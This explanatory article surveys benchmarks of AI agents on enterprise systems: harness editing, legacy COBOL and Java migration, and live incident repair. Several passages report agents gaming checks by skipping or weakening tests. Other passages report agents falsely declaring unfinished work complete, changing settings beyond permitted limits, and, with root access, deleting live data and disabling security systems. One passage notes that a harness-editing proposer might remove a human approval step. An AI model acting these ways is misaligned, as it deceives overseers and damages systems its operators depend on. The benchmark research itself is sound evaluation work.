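Every model improved. On the Kubernetes faults, Qwen with the edited harness beat GPT-5.5 with the default one by 19 points, and GPT-5.4-mini ended up above both larger GPT models. This is good evidence that the edits corrected something about the environment, since a fix for one model's quirks would be unlikely to help another company's model so much. Reusable edits are also convenient for a company that changes models every few months, because it would have to repeat any retraining each time. However, the scores cover whole benchmarks, including the tasks the proposer learned from. GPT-5.5, the strongest of these models, gained only 10.7 points on the service desk, so a better model may already avoid some of the mistakes the edits prevent.

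### A server that rejects empty fields

One of the service-desk repairs shows how small such a mistake can be. Suppose an agent wants to mark an incident as resolved. The tool for updating incidents has many optional fields, and the model fills in the whole form (the field names here are invented):

```
incident:         INC0042
state:            resolved
assigned_to:      ""
parent_incident:  null
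```

The first two lines are right and are all the task needs. But the server may require `assigned_to`, if present, to contain a person's ID, in which case it rejects the entire call. The agent receives an error and either tries again, perhaps with a made-up ID, or decides that it lacks permission and gives up.

After the repair, the model writes the same call, but the harness deletes any field that is null, empty or filled with a placeholder before sending it. The server receives only the incident number and the new state, and accepts them.

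The edit records the rule in a few lines of code. Without it, a capable model could still work out the rule from the error message, but it would have to do so again on each new task, and the company would pay for the failed calls each time.

Such a repair can also go wrong. A user may want a field to be empty, for instance to unassign an incident from someone who has left the company. If the harness deletes that field, the rest of the call may succeed and the agent may report that the job is done, even though the incident is still assigned to that person. An engineer would need to check for cases like this before using the edit on real tickets, and can do so because each change is ordinary code that a person can read, test and undo.

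The proposer also removed misleading fields from the descriptions of service-desk tools. In the finance tests, it replaced raw spreadsheet edits with operations that add or change a whole row.

### Conventions and shortcuts

A second kind of edit added rules missing from the tools' descriptions. On the service desk, an incident's priority, impact and urgency are linked, so the edited harness includes a rule that an agent changing one has to update the others. For the finance tests, it specifies that phrases such as "last month" refer to the simulation's clock, which may differ from the date the model would otherwise use.

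These instructions are much like the sentence about warehouse scanners that an engineer could add to the furniture shop's AGENTS.md, except that the proposer worked them out from failures, so nobody had to remember them. It could find a rule only if the grader checked it. If the shop's tests measured just the speed of the checkout page, no failed attempt would reveal the rule about the scanners.

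The finance harness also tells the agent to look over the situation before changing anything. The agent broke a guardrail in 4 out of 100 tasks, down from 20. This may matter more than the rise in the average score to a company about to give an agent write access to its accounts.

The third kind of edit shortened the agent's search by doing part of the work in advance. For the Kubernetes faults, the proposer wrote a tool that reads the snapshot and ranks the likely upstream causes, so the agent starts with a shortlist. For finance, it wrote calculators for dates and sums so that the language model doesn't have to reason through them every time.

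With the shortlist, the agent ran almost as many commands as before but drew better conclusions from them. The average number of true causes it named per task rose from 0.45 to 0.78, and the average number of components it wrongly blamed fell from 0.79 to 0.33. It did worse on some tasks because it kept looking upstream after finding the right answer. Part of the gain may come from learning how this benchmark distinguishes a cause from its background, and an SRE would probably not mind if the agent's report mentioned both. The rise in true causes is harder to explain that way.

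Esakkiraja and colleagues can't say how much each edit contributed, since they compared the harnesses only before and after the whole process. A company that wanted to copy the most useful edit by hand wouldn't know which one to choose.

### Was it the environment or the starting harness?

The service-desk gain looks less specific to its environment when compared with the paper's result for Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Codex scored 41.7% on those tasks without any editing, and StarHarness scored 43.7%, a difference of two tasks out of 103. Codex already cleans up the tool descriptions it receives through MCP, so it avoids many calls that the server would reject. A company that switched from Stirrup to Codex would have got most of the improvement without editing the harness.

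So the mismatch was real, but a good part of it was between this server and a rather basic harness. StarHarness still outperformed Codex in all three environments. It also beat GEPA, a method that rewrites only the agent's instructions, by 14 to 22 points. But GEPA started from a different harness, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new tools and repaired calls added.

The service-desk results also bear on a disagreement about why agents fail at this work. Malay and colleagues concluded that the main problem is planning, not tools. Giving agents step-by-step plans written by people raised the scores of three weaker models by 14 to 35 points, while adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference. But even with a human plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 33.3% of service-desk tasks, compared with 55.7% in customer service and 56.5% in human resources. The service-desk score may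 have been lower because a correct plan doesn't help much if the server rejects the calls that carry it out. Planning probably accounts for more of the failures that remain with the edited harness, where GPT-5.4 passed 72.8% of the individual checks but finished only 43.7% of the tasks.

Harness editing may not work everywhere. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tried a similar method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They edited the harness using 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the edits.

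They also compared editing the harness with making more attempts. Without automatic tests to guide the agent, making five independent attempts and having the model pick the best raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%. Putting the same effort into editing the harness lowered the average slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%. StarHarness has no comparison of this kind, and running the agent several times might achieve some of the same gains with less effort.

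That option works for diagnosing a recorded fault, which an agent can do five times before comparing its answers, but not for resolving a customer's ticket on the live system. There, the first attempt changes the records, so the agent can't make the later attempts from the same starting point.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Wang and colleagues point out that a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve at all, so a better harness helps little there. Editing the harness helped a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 43.3 to 77.5 points with the same number of moves, partly because the agent wrote itself tools for tracking what had changed on the screen. The agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so the test doesn't show whether the gains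 would carry over to new games. It is still relevant to companies, because their private systems are more like an unfamiliar game than a standard command line.

Even where editing the harness works, it may not extend what a model can do. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran agents up to 128 times on each task to separate tasks an agent never solves from those it sometimes solves. On a test of predicting criminal charges, an edited harness raised a small model's first-attempt success rate by 25 points, but about 21 of those points came from cases the model could already sometimes solve. On the hard questions in two other tests, none of the edited harnesses they selected did better than the original harness with a larger model, or with the same model given more reasoning.

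One exception was a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts the agent never found the article it needed. The edited harness searched for the name the first search had returned, and the agent then answered correctly 122 times.

Companies benefit when an agent more reliably completes tasks it can already solve, since live systems rarely allow a second try. But the hardest incidents may still need a stronger model or a person.

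### Newer models on the same benchmarks

Models have improved since the StarHarness tests, and Artificial Analysis now publishes scores on all three benchmarks. Its task sets differ and are partly private, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those above.

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* on Kubernetes faults with a score of 56.2%. The best score in May 2026 was 47%. In *ITBench*, the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, agents resolved 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios, though under different rules. Artificial Analysis tests every model in the ordinary Stirrup harness, and none has reached the 75.0% that the older GPT-5.4 scored on the 40 public tasks after four edits.

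Progress on the company workflows has been slower. Claude Fable 5 leads Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* with 51.1% across all eight types of work, about the same as in July. On the service desk, one of the hardest parts, Esakkiraja and colleagues quote a score of 48.1% for Claude Fable 5, practically the same as GPT-5.5 with the edited harness. This plateau could mean that stronger models alone don't overcome the mismatch with the environment, or that some of the tasks or checks are faulty.

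On AutomationBench, by contrast, scores have risen sharply within months. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported a best score of 48.6%, with finance the hardest area. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* now lists Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3%. Under the stricter rule that a task counts only if the agent finishes all of it, the best score was 9.9% in April, and Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* now shows 56.32%. A company that had waited a few months for better models might have gained as much on these workflows as StarHarness gained by editing the software around the model.

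### What the furniture shop would have to supply

StarHarness supports the claim that a company can adapt an agent to one system with enough work, and that an agent can do much of that work. It gives less support to the idea that one agent can work with any system. The researchers tried the edited harnesses on new tasks and models, but each environment got its own edits, and a rule about empty fields on one server may be wrong for the next. The edits can also go out of date when somebody upgrades the server.

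The larger obstacle is getting enough tasks. The loop needs dozens of them, each with an answer that a computer can check and a system that it can reset after every attempt. ServiceNow had these because researchers had already built the benchmarks, and EnterpriseOps-Gym took a team of more than 160 people. The furniture shop has fifty incidents from last year and may have kept the logs for some of them, but it would have to reconstruct what the agent could have seen at the time, write down the true cause and build a copy of the stock database that the agent could safely change. A large company with good records could manage this. For a small one, it might be cheaper to have the two people who know about the scanners write a page of notes.

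The tests also leave out much of the access problem. In the Kubernetes tests, the agent read a recording, so it could not break anything or run an experiment to confirm its diagnosis. Shepard and Salimans left out logins, and an agent in their simulation can call any application it finds. EnterpriseOps-Gym does include rules about who may do what, but when a task was impossible or against policy, the best model declined it without side effects only 53.9% of the time.

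The proposer also needs access to read the agent's traces, which in a real company would contain any customer data the agent had looked at, and to rewrite the code through which the agent acts. If that code includes a step that asks an engineer for approval, removing the step might well raise the score. StarHarness limits the proposer to certain folders, and a company that copied the method would want to keep its credentials and approval rules outside those folders.

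## COBOL and other languages with little public code

ServiceNow's tests used Kubernetes, spreadsheets and other software that appears often in models' training data. Many companies also depend on languages that appear there far less often. Hundreds of billions of lines of COBOL still run in banks, governments and airlines, according to TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work*. Fortran is used for scientific simulations, and trading firms analyse market data in Q, the language of the kdb+ database. The owners of these systems publish little of their code, so the systems are a good test of whether agents can adapt to "any" infrastructure.

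Old programs are also often the only record of a company's business rules. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) points out that an insurer's COBOL may calculate what a customer owes from rules that nobody wrote down anywhere else. This is slightly easier than the furniture shop's scanner problem because the rules are at least in a file, but an agent still has to recognise which lines of code are rules that matter.

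### Legacy-Bench

Legacy-Bench is a set of hundreds of tasks covering six language families. It comes from Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid.

| Language | Share of tasks | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 46% | Payroll, insurance claims, financial settlement |
| Java 7 | 32% | Business software, warehouse logistics |
| BASIC | 6% | Accounting |
| C89, an early standard version of C | 5% | Low-level systems programming |
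| Fortran | 5% | Physics simulation |
| Assembly | 5% | Reading the code built into hardware |

(Java 7 is old rather than rare, since there is plenty of public Java.)

In each task the agent gets written instructions, source files and a working environment, and hidden tests check the result. The agent may have to fix a bug, write new code or migrate a program to another language. One COBOL task concerns the charges that railways pay for using one another's wagons. The agent has to debug four modules, write a fifth and produce three output files in which every record has an exact length in bytes.

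Factory tested 12 combinations of model and agent. Pass rates ranged from 16.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 42.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex. By comparison, the leading models score over 70% on well-known tests of modern code.

COBOL was the hardest language, accounting for 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34.8% on COBOL and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1%, yet the two tied on Java 7 at 54.2%. Part of the COBOL gap between the two models therefore probably depends on how each developer trained its model, which a developer can change. Tchourakov and colleagues describe agents' ability to fix or write COBOL as near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 34.8% score. Scores in the smaller languages were just as uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 81.0% of the BASIC tasks, while GLM-5 completed 67% of the Fortran migrations but fixed none of the assembly bugs.

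Factory has an interest in how Droid compares with its rivals. In Factory's *Legacy Bench* results, Droid beat the model developers' own agents with all four models tested in both, but only by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Factory has published just ten of the tasks, so outsiders can't check much of its results. The low scores overall are easier to believe, because a company that sells agents has little reason to make them look worse than they are.

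### Errors that give no signal

Agents succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at writing new code, and about twice as often at writing new code as at migration. They did best at fixing bugs in Java 7. When a Java program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace (a list of the function calls that were under way), which the agent can read before changing the code and trying again.

A COBOL program with a mistake in it often doesn't crash. COBOL programs declare the layout of each number. For example, `PIC 9(3)V99` means three digits, a decimal point that the file doesn't store, and two more digits, so the file stores 125.50 as 12550. If an agent writes a second program that declares the same field as `PIC 9(4)V9`, that program compiles and runs, but it reads the amount as 1,255.0 and reports the wrong total.

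In a similar case, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125 in a payroll task. The error carried through to the totals, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. In 97% of failures across the benchmark, the agent concluded that it had solved the task.

Someone fixing a visible bug also starts with a program that is mostly right. An agent writing a new COBOL module has to get every field width and rounding rule right itself, with little to warn it of mistakes. In a migration, it must first work out the field widths and rounding rules the old program used.

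Tchourakov and colleagues argue that the difficulty of a migration depends on the new language, not the old one. Agents moved Fortran programs to C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, presumably because they can read Fortran well enough and check their work in C++. The new language can't be the whole explanation, since agents rarely succeeded in moving COBOL to Java, Rust or C++, which they also know well. COBOL's decimal arithmetic has no direct equivalent in most modern languages, and other systems may reject a file that is off by one byte.

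### Newer models on COBOL

Factory last updated its scores in April 2026, and models have improved a lot since. In October, *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest models were much better at COBOL, Fortran and other rare languages, and mostly passed OpenAI's own tests.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* independently tests whether models can rewrite existing programs in another language without changing how the programs behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% at about $44 a test, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5% at about $61, and Claude Fable 5 scored 55.1%. These scores combine COBOL-to-Java migration with translation between modern languages, so the scores for COBOL alone may well be lower. A bank could still make good use of an agent that is right two-thirds of the time if the bank can identify the agent's errors.

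### A shopping-centre system in Visual Basic

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, by Alves, Politowski and Montandon, shows in more detail what agents get wrong on a real system. It describes a project in Minas Gerais, Brazil, to move parts of a business system for shopping centres to C#, a current Microsoft language. The system is over twenty years old, has more than 200 clients and was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Alves is the engineer who maintains it.

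The researchers chose 12 features from two add-on modules, ranging from a list of colours to a purchase-request form with several levels of approval. Before the agent started, people put the old code for each feature in a folder the agent could read but not change, and wrote notes on that code, the goal and the coding conventions. They also designed the new system's structure, supplied a template for it and kept the old database to avoid moving data. Alves then read the old code and listed 331 things it did: 160 business rules and 171 database operations.

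Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got one standard prompt for each feature and no further human help. Alves checked the new code against the list.

| Features | Rules reproduced | Database operations reproduced | Both together | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple | 83% | 100% | 92% | $1.66 |
| Four medium | 85% | 77% | 81% | $4.97 |
| Two complex | 42% | 51% | 47% | $10.23 |

The agent reproduced 70% of the list in about an hour for about $50, but only one of the 12 features did everything the old version did.

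The agent left something out in 94 of the 100 failures and did something wrong in the other six. The code for what it left out was in the folder. For example, the old purchase-request program e-mailed the managers who had to approve a large request and held the request until they acted. The new version saved the request without e-mailing anyone. It would have passed a test that only checked whether users could submit a request.

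The agent tended to miss rules that were outside the main code for a feature. For example, it dropped a small filter in the screen code for the list of brands that hid invalid records. It did much better where the original programmers had kept the rules together. In three of the medium features written this way, it reproduced over 90% of the rules, a higher share than in five of the six simple features.

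Alves's list would probably have been the most useful thing to give the agent, but it seems to have been used only for marking. A company with no one left who understands the old code can't write such a list, and it might not notice if something went missing.

This small study covered two complex features, and one person judged the results. Alves and colleagues expect that several rounds with human feedback would work better than a single attempt.

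### Java, where public code is plentiful

A shortage of public code can't explain all of these failures, because agents have also struggled to migrate Java.

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) collected 228 public projects that worked on Java 8 but not on Java 17. To succeed, an agent had to make the project compile on Java 17 and pass all its original tests. It also had to keep test coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, within five percentage points of where it started. The coverage requirement catches an agent that deletes a failing test, or the code it tests, to pass.

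The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the original tests on 63.2% of projects but met all three conditions on only 52.3%. The coverage check therefore rejected about 25 apparent successes. In one project, the agent had set the build software to skip the two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 changed a test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java. May and colleagues found that many such tricks lowered coverage by less than five points, so even 52.3% is probably slightly too high.

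OpenRewrite, a conventional rule-based tool, scored 7.0%, though its makers intend it to help programmers rather than replace them. On a similar benchmark for upgrading code from Java 8 to 17, Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, at 53.33%. These models are all from 2025, and current ones should do considerably better.

Moving a program to a different framework is harder. A framework supplies an application's basic structure, such as how it handles web requests and connects to its database. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) uses 34 applications that experts wrote in each of three Java frameworks: Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. This gave 204 possible migrations from one framework to another. Each migrated application had to compile, start up and then pass tests of its behaviour.

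Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the behaviour tests for the 29 small applications, at 15.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for the five larger ones, at 12.2%. Across all five agents, only one migration passed every test. With Claude Opus 4.6, 87% of the larger migrations compiled but 40% started, so a company that checked only whether the code compiled would badly overrate the agent.

When the instructions were split into "skills", separate files of guidance, Claude's small applications compiled 93% of the time instead of 47%, but its score on the behaviour tests fell from 12% to 7%.

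These scores may understate what the agents can do, because each agent had one attempt per task and the researchers attributed 33% to 62% of test-stage failures on the small applications to network or infrastructure trouble. They may also overstate it, because the applications came from public projects that the models had probably seen in training. As in the Brazilian system, much of the difficulty seems to come from behaviour that depends on many files and settings at once.

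### Training a model on a small amount of Q

Where public code is scarce, a company can try training a model on what there is. *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* (Hogan, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect did this. They found about 1.6 million tokens of usable Q code and documentation, while Google had over 500,000 times as much material for Gemini.

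Models could already read Q much better than they could write it. Claude Opus 4 translated 90.4% of the test programs from Q into working Python, but wrote working Q from a description only 27.2% of the time.

The team trained open Qwen 2.5 models in three stages. The models first learned to predict raw Q text, then trained on worked exercises, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for writing programs that passed automatic tests. The exercises were 678 programming puzzles with known Python solutions, which a model translated into Q. At first the model wrote both the programs and their tests, and it learned to write trivially easy tests, so the team had to separate the two jobs and check the final set by hand.

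Side experiments on the model with 7 billion parameters show what the first two stages added.

| Training | Held-out puzzles solved, out of 136 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Raw Q text | 7 |
| Raw Q text, then exercises | 51 |
| Exercises only | 63 |

After reinforcement learning, this model solved about 31% of the puzzles at the first attempt. That figure is an average over 40 tries at each puzzle, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from 6.6% before training to 59% after all three stages.

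A small body of code can be enough, but the raw code did little by itself for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the improvement came from exercises that a computer could check. The raw text was more useful than it appears from the table, because larger models gained more from it and it helped the team solve new puzzles when the supply of exercises had stopped growing.

A trading firm should be cautious about the 59%, because the puzzles call for Q that looks like Python, whereas people mostly use Q to query databases. Hogan and colleagues also found informally that the models often answered general questions about Q better before being trained on the exercises.

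Claude Sonnet 4 also improved without any training when it got feedback on its failures, a short guide to Q and some examples. With four attempts at each puzzle, it solved 68.4% with this help and 31.6% without it. The trained 32-billion-parameter model solved roughly 70% in four attempts without the help. GPT-4.1, however, gained nothing from the guide.

Morgan Stanley has since released a larger model, with 72 billion parameters. According to *qqWen 72B RL*, the model did well enough after training on the raw text that the team skipped the exercises, hoping that this would make its Q less like Python. The bank lists no test scores for it. Newer general models have also come out since Claude Opus 4, so a firm choosing between the two approaches today would need to run the comparison again.

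Specialised training has worked for COBOL too. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes a model that substantially outperformed general ones at writing and translating COBOL. Experienced COBOL developers found it more reliable but still thought it needed human oversight and knowledge of the surrounding system.

### Getting access to a mainframe

Much COBOL runs on mainframes, large machines that banks and governments use for work that must not stop. Legacy-Bench ran its COBOL tasks in an ordinary container and only approximated the mainframe software that schedules jobs and processes transactions. On a real mainframe, programmers often work through restricted terminals and submit jobs in batches. An agent there needs a special harness and may wait much longer to find out whether a change worked.

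A migration initially needs less access than a live repair, because the agent can read a copy of the old code and propose a new program without touching production. But to show that the two programs behave alike, someone has to run both on realistic data, which for a bank means customers' accounts or a convincing substitute. According to TechRadar, Anthropic suggests that AI write tests to compare the outputs and that people decide whether those tests are enough.

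People who do this work still supervise it closely. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition*, Paul Holland, chief technology officer of Astadia, describes using AI to write a specification from the old program and then a coding assistant to write Java from that specification. He stresses that the process is "not autonomous". Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant thinks the mainframes are a bigger problem than the language, because few people can say with confidence that a replacement will be as reliable. Even Anthropic, which sells Claude Code for such projects, says in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* that agents can finish the code in months but that change management still determines how long the project takes.

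## Agents repairing running systems in Incident-Arena and InfraBench

An agent repairing a running service, unlike one migrating COBOL, has to change the system while people are using it, and a wrong change can make things worse. ServiceNow's Kubernetes tests didn't cover this because the agent only had to diagnose faults from recordings. Several benchmarks from 2026 let agents change running systems with simulated users, then test whether the repair worked.

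### Twenty tasks with an hour for each

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 repair tasks in three applications on Kubernetes. Thirteen use a Slack-like workplace chat system that the researchers built and ran as 45 services. Six use Frappe's open-source business software, and one uses Saleor, an open-source online shop. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the application, simulated traffic and one or more planted faults. In one Frappe task, for example, users can't create records because the database permissions are wrong, and background jobs fail because of a bad setting in the job queue.

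The agent gets a short description of the problem, read-only access to logs and performance data, and a limited set of ways to change the system. It has an hour and declares when it has finished. Ten combinations of model and harness each attempted every task three times at each available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

An attempt must pass two checks. In the first, simulated users keep working for three minutes after the agent stops, and error rates and response times must stay close to healthy levels. In the second, the test software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task permitted. To validate the checks, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted correct repair passed every task and that doing nothing failed every task.

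### Three levels of access

Incident-Arena has three levels of access:

- A confined agent can use only specific tools for diagnosis and repair.
- A shell-visible agent can also open a command line inside selected parts of the application, mostly without administrator rights and with files it can read but not change.
- A build-capable agent can edit the source code of one service and rebuild it.

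The benchmark can't be used to tell how many more faults an agent repairs at each level of access, which a company would want to know when deciding what to grant. Each task has one fixed level, and the tasks differ in other ways too. Agents get build access only for faults in the code, so a difference between build-capable and confined agents could simply mean that code faults are harder to repair. The kinds of fault also differ between applications. Fu and colleagues say these traits overlap too much for causal conclusions, and they give no pass rates by access level.

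A proper test would give the same models the same fault at two levels of access. The design seems to allow this, since faults in the code can be paired with any of the three access levels.

### Pass rates

According to the paper's abstract, the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its attempts. (A breakdown by task shows 36 passes in 60 attempts, or 60.0%. The abstract's figure would fit 36 passes in 56, so it may leave out four attempts.) The table averages over all reasoning settings.

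| Model | Attempts passed | Chance that three attempts at a task all pass | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% | $2.30 |

The other four models passed between 25.6% and 30.7%. With only 20 tasks, the order at the top is uncertain. The 95% range is 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. Results also varied widely between tasks. On one task with three faults, GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13. On another, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4. A company could not safely use either model's average to predict how well that model would repair the company's own faults.

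Newer models are better at this work. Claude Opus improved by 18 points between versions 5 and 5.5, so results from early 2026 models are probably out of date.

### The right repair that still fails

The service recovered in 2,129 of the 3,000 attempts, but nearly half of those recoveries (990) failed the second check because the agent had made a repair that would not last, changed something it shouldn't have, or broken some other safety condition. On one task, the chat service recovered in all 150 attempts, but only 15 passed.

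Agents often found the fault quickly, and the median agent took its first correct action after 3.3 minutes. Of the 2,967 attempts with usable records, 55% included every action in the researchers' solution, but only 59% of those passed. Of the attempts missing at least one of those actions, 5.5% passed.

In one of the chat-system tasks, an agent can identify the cause of the problem and still fail. A database maintenance job collides with user traffic. Suppose the job starts at the beginning of every minute and messages stall each time (the times here are invented). The agent sees the stalls on a graph, matches them to the job and moves the job to 20 seconds past the minute. The stalls stop, the error rate returns to normal and the agent declares that it has finished. But the only safe time for the job is between 40 and 50 seconds past, when traffic is reliably light. At 20 seconds past,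 the job narrowly missed the traffic during the test and could collide with it on a busier day.

On the simplest task of this kind, the service recovered in 149 of 150 attempts, but 41 of those failed the second check. Across the benchmark, 145 attempts took every action in the reference solution but failed that check because the agent chose an unsafe time for the job. This was the most common reason for such failures, so the 55% seems to include agents that changed the right setting to the wrong value. In another 38 cases, the agent fixed a pool of database connections and then raised it past its upper limit. The furniture shop's agent would make the same mistake if it raised the checkout service's limit and cut off the warehouse scanners.

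Other agents made a correct repair and stopped too soon. Fu and colleagues count 340 attempts in which every action was in place but the service was still outside its normal range. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent had not cleared up. (The counts are approximate, since another table has only 246 attempts that failed the first check alone.)

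Agents also did worse when they kept making changes after the full repair, passing 53.0% of the time compared with 69.6% when they made no further changes. This is partly because an agent that sees the service still failing has more reason to keep changing it. But the pattern also appears within individual tasks. On 11 of 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took five minutes or more.

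Fu and colleagues recommend checking the service under load and otherwise leaving the repair alone. A company could build part of this into the harness, for example by having it reject an agent's "done" until the service has stayed healthy for ten minutes. That would help with backlogs and with agents declaring success too early, but it wouldn't catch the badly timed maintenance job, because the service looks healthy in that case.

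### Changes outside the permitted list

In 448 failed attempts, the agent changed a setting the task did not allow it to change. The researchers had detailed records for 439 of these attempts.

| What the agent changed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Something in a different part of the system from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right part of the system | 70 |
| The right setting, but past its permitted limit | 57 |
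| Protected settings of the PostgreSQL database server | 51 |

Not all of these changes caused visible harm, and the agents may not have known exactly what the task allowed, because the researchers hid the checks and kept the instructions short. (UnderSpecBench, a separate benchmark, tests how agents overstep when their instructions are vague.) But in every case the agent had enough access to make a change that the person responsible for the task would have refused.

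Tighter roles would prevent some of this. A company could reasonably block changes to the database server's protected settings in advance, but it couldn't block changes to the wrong part of the system without knowing where the fault was. A role also can't help when the agent needs permission to change a setting but picks a bad value. To prevent that, the company needs a rule about the value itself, such as a maximum number of connections, and someone has to know what the limit should be.

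### More reasoning

Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. Among the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty range for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so there may be no benefit. The gain was larger, 9.7 points, on tasks with several faults, perhaps because an agent can easily find one fault and miss the next. In 595 attempts at those tasks, the agent carried out only part of the repair, and in 549 of those 595 it declared the job complete.

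### InfraBench gives agents root access

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with root access, which is control of the administrator account that can change anything on a machine. Its 12 tasks cover more of a company's infrastructure than Incident-Arena's do. In one, the agent must turn a physical server back on through its remote power controls. Others involve a misconfigured network connection, a damaged storage cluster, or an application that can't reach its database. An attempt typically lasts up to 30 minutes.

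The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, giving each combination three attempts at every task. Average scores ranged from 45.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 89.2% for Claude Fable 5. These scores include partial credit, and Claude Fable 5 fully completed the task in only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%).

Gao and colleagues also sorted the individual checks by what they tested.

| Kind of check | What it tests | Passed |
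|---|---|---|
| Function | The service works and its data is consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a fresh application of the settings | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | No leftover files, stale settings or open incident records remain | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

The three rows come from different mixes of tasks, so the large fall from 91.5% to 38.9% may partly reflect that difference. All the cleanup checks belong to two tasks, so the 38.9% is weak evidence of how often agents would clean up in other tasks.

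One of those two tasks comes from a real incident at a university computing centre that shares research data through software called Pelican. After staff rebuilt a server, it had a new digital identity, but the central registry still trusted the old one, so users could not fetch their data. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped investigating. Others corrected the identity but made another server unreachable. The best attempts usually restored everything except for a leftover marker showing that the incident was still open. Agents passed one of the 54 cleanup checks on this task.

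An open marker is much less serious than an outage, though it could lead an engineer to investigate a problem that no longer exists. The other cleanup task, on a system that schedules computing jobs, is more worrying because the leftovers included old scheduler limits, which could affect later work. A company would need to decide which of these duties matter and include them in the agent's instructions.

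### Damage done with root access

Root access let some agents take harmful shortcuts. In tasks on Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, some agents deleted one machine's live data to force that machine to rejoin the others. In a storage task where one security rule was blocking the installation, some agents switched off the whole security system on seven machines.

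Gao and colleagues reviewed 16,511 recorded commands and flagged five as destructive file operations or broad security bypasses. That is a low rate, but a single deletion can matter more than thousands of harmless commands. The researchers also had logs for only 515 of the 648 attempts and no complete record of which commands the reviewing model had cleared.

Inspecting a broken system can damage it. In one task, the agent had to recover data from a write-ahead log, a file where a database stores recent changes before merging them into its main file. Opening the database can trigger that merge and destroy the evidence needed for the repair. With 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent made this mistake at least once. The safe approach was to copy the files first and investigate the copy. A program that opens a file to read it may also change it, so read access, the lowest of the four levels in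 the furniture shop, is not always harmless.

### Why the two scores aren't comparable

Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, in both benchmarks, and its scores were very different.

| | Incident-Arena | InfraBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20, all in applications on Kubernetes | 12, from server power to applications |
| Access | Selected tools and services | Root |
| Time | One hour | Typically 30 minutes |
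| Main score | Share of attempts that pass both checks | Average partial credit |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 83.1% |

Much of the more than twofold difference in agents' success between Incident-Arena and InfraBench may come from the scoring rather than from root access. An agent that restores a service but leaves one duty undone gets no credit in Incident-Arena and partial credit in most InfraBench tasks.

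InfraBench's partial credit is also unusual. The weight of each check is

(1 − share of attempts that passed it) + 0.1

so a check that 95% of attempts passed has a weight of 0.15, and one that 5% passed has a weight of 1.05. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest might score about 53% instead of 87.5%. This prevents easy checks from inflating the scores, but it means that the weights depend on which models the researchers happened to test first.

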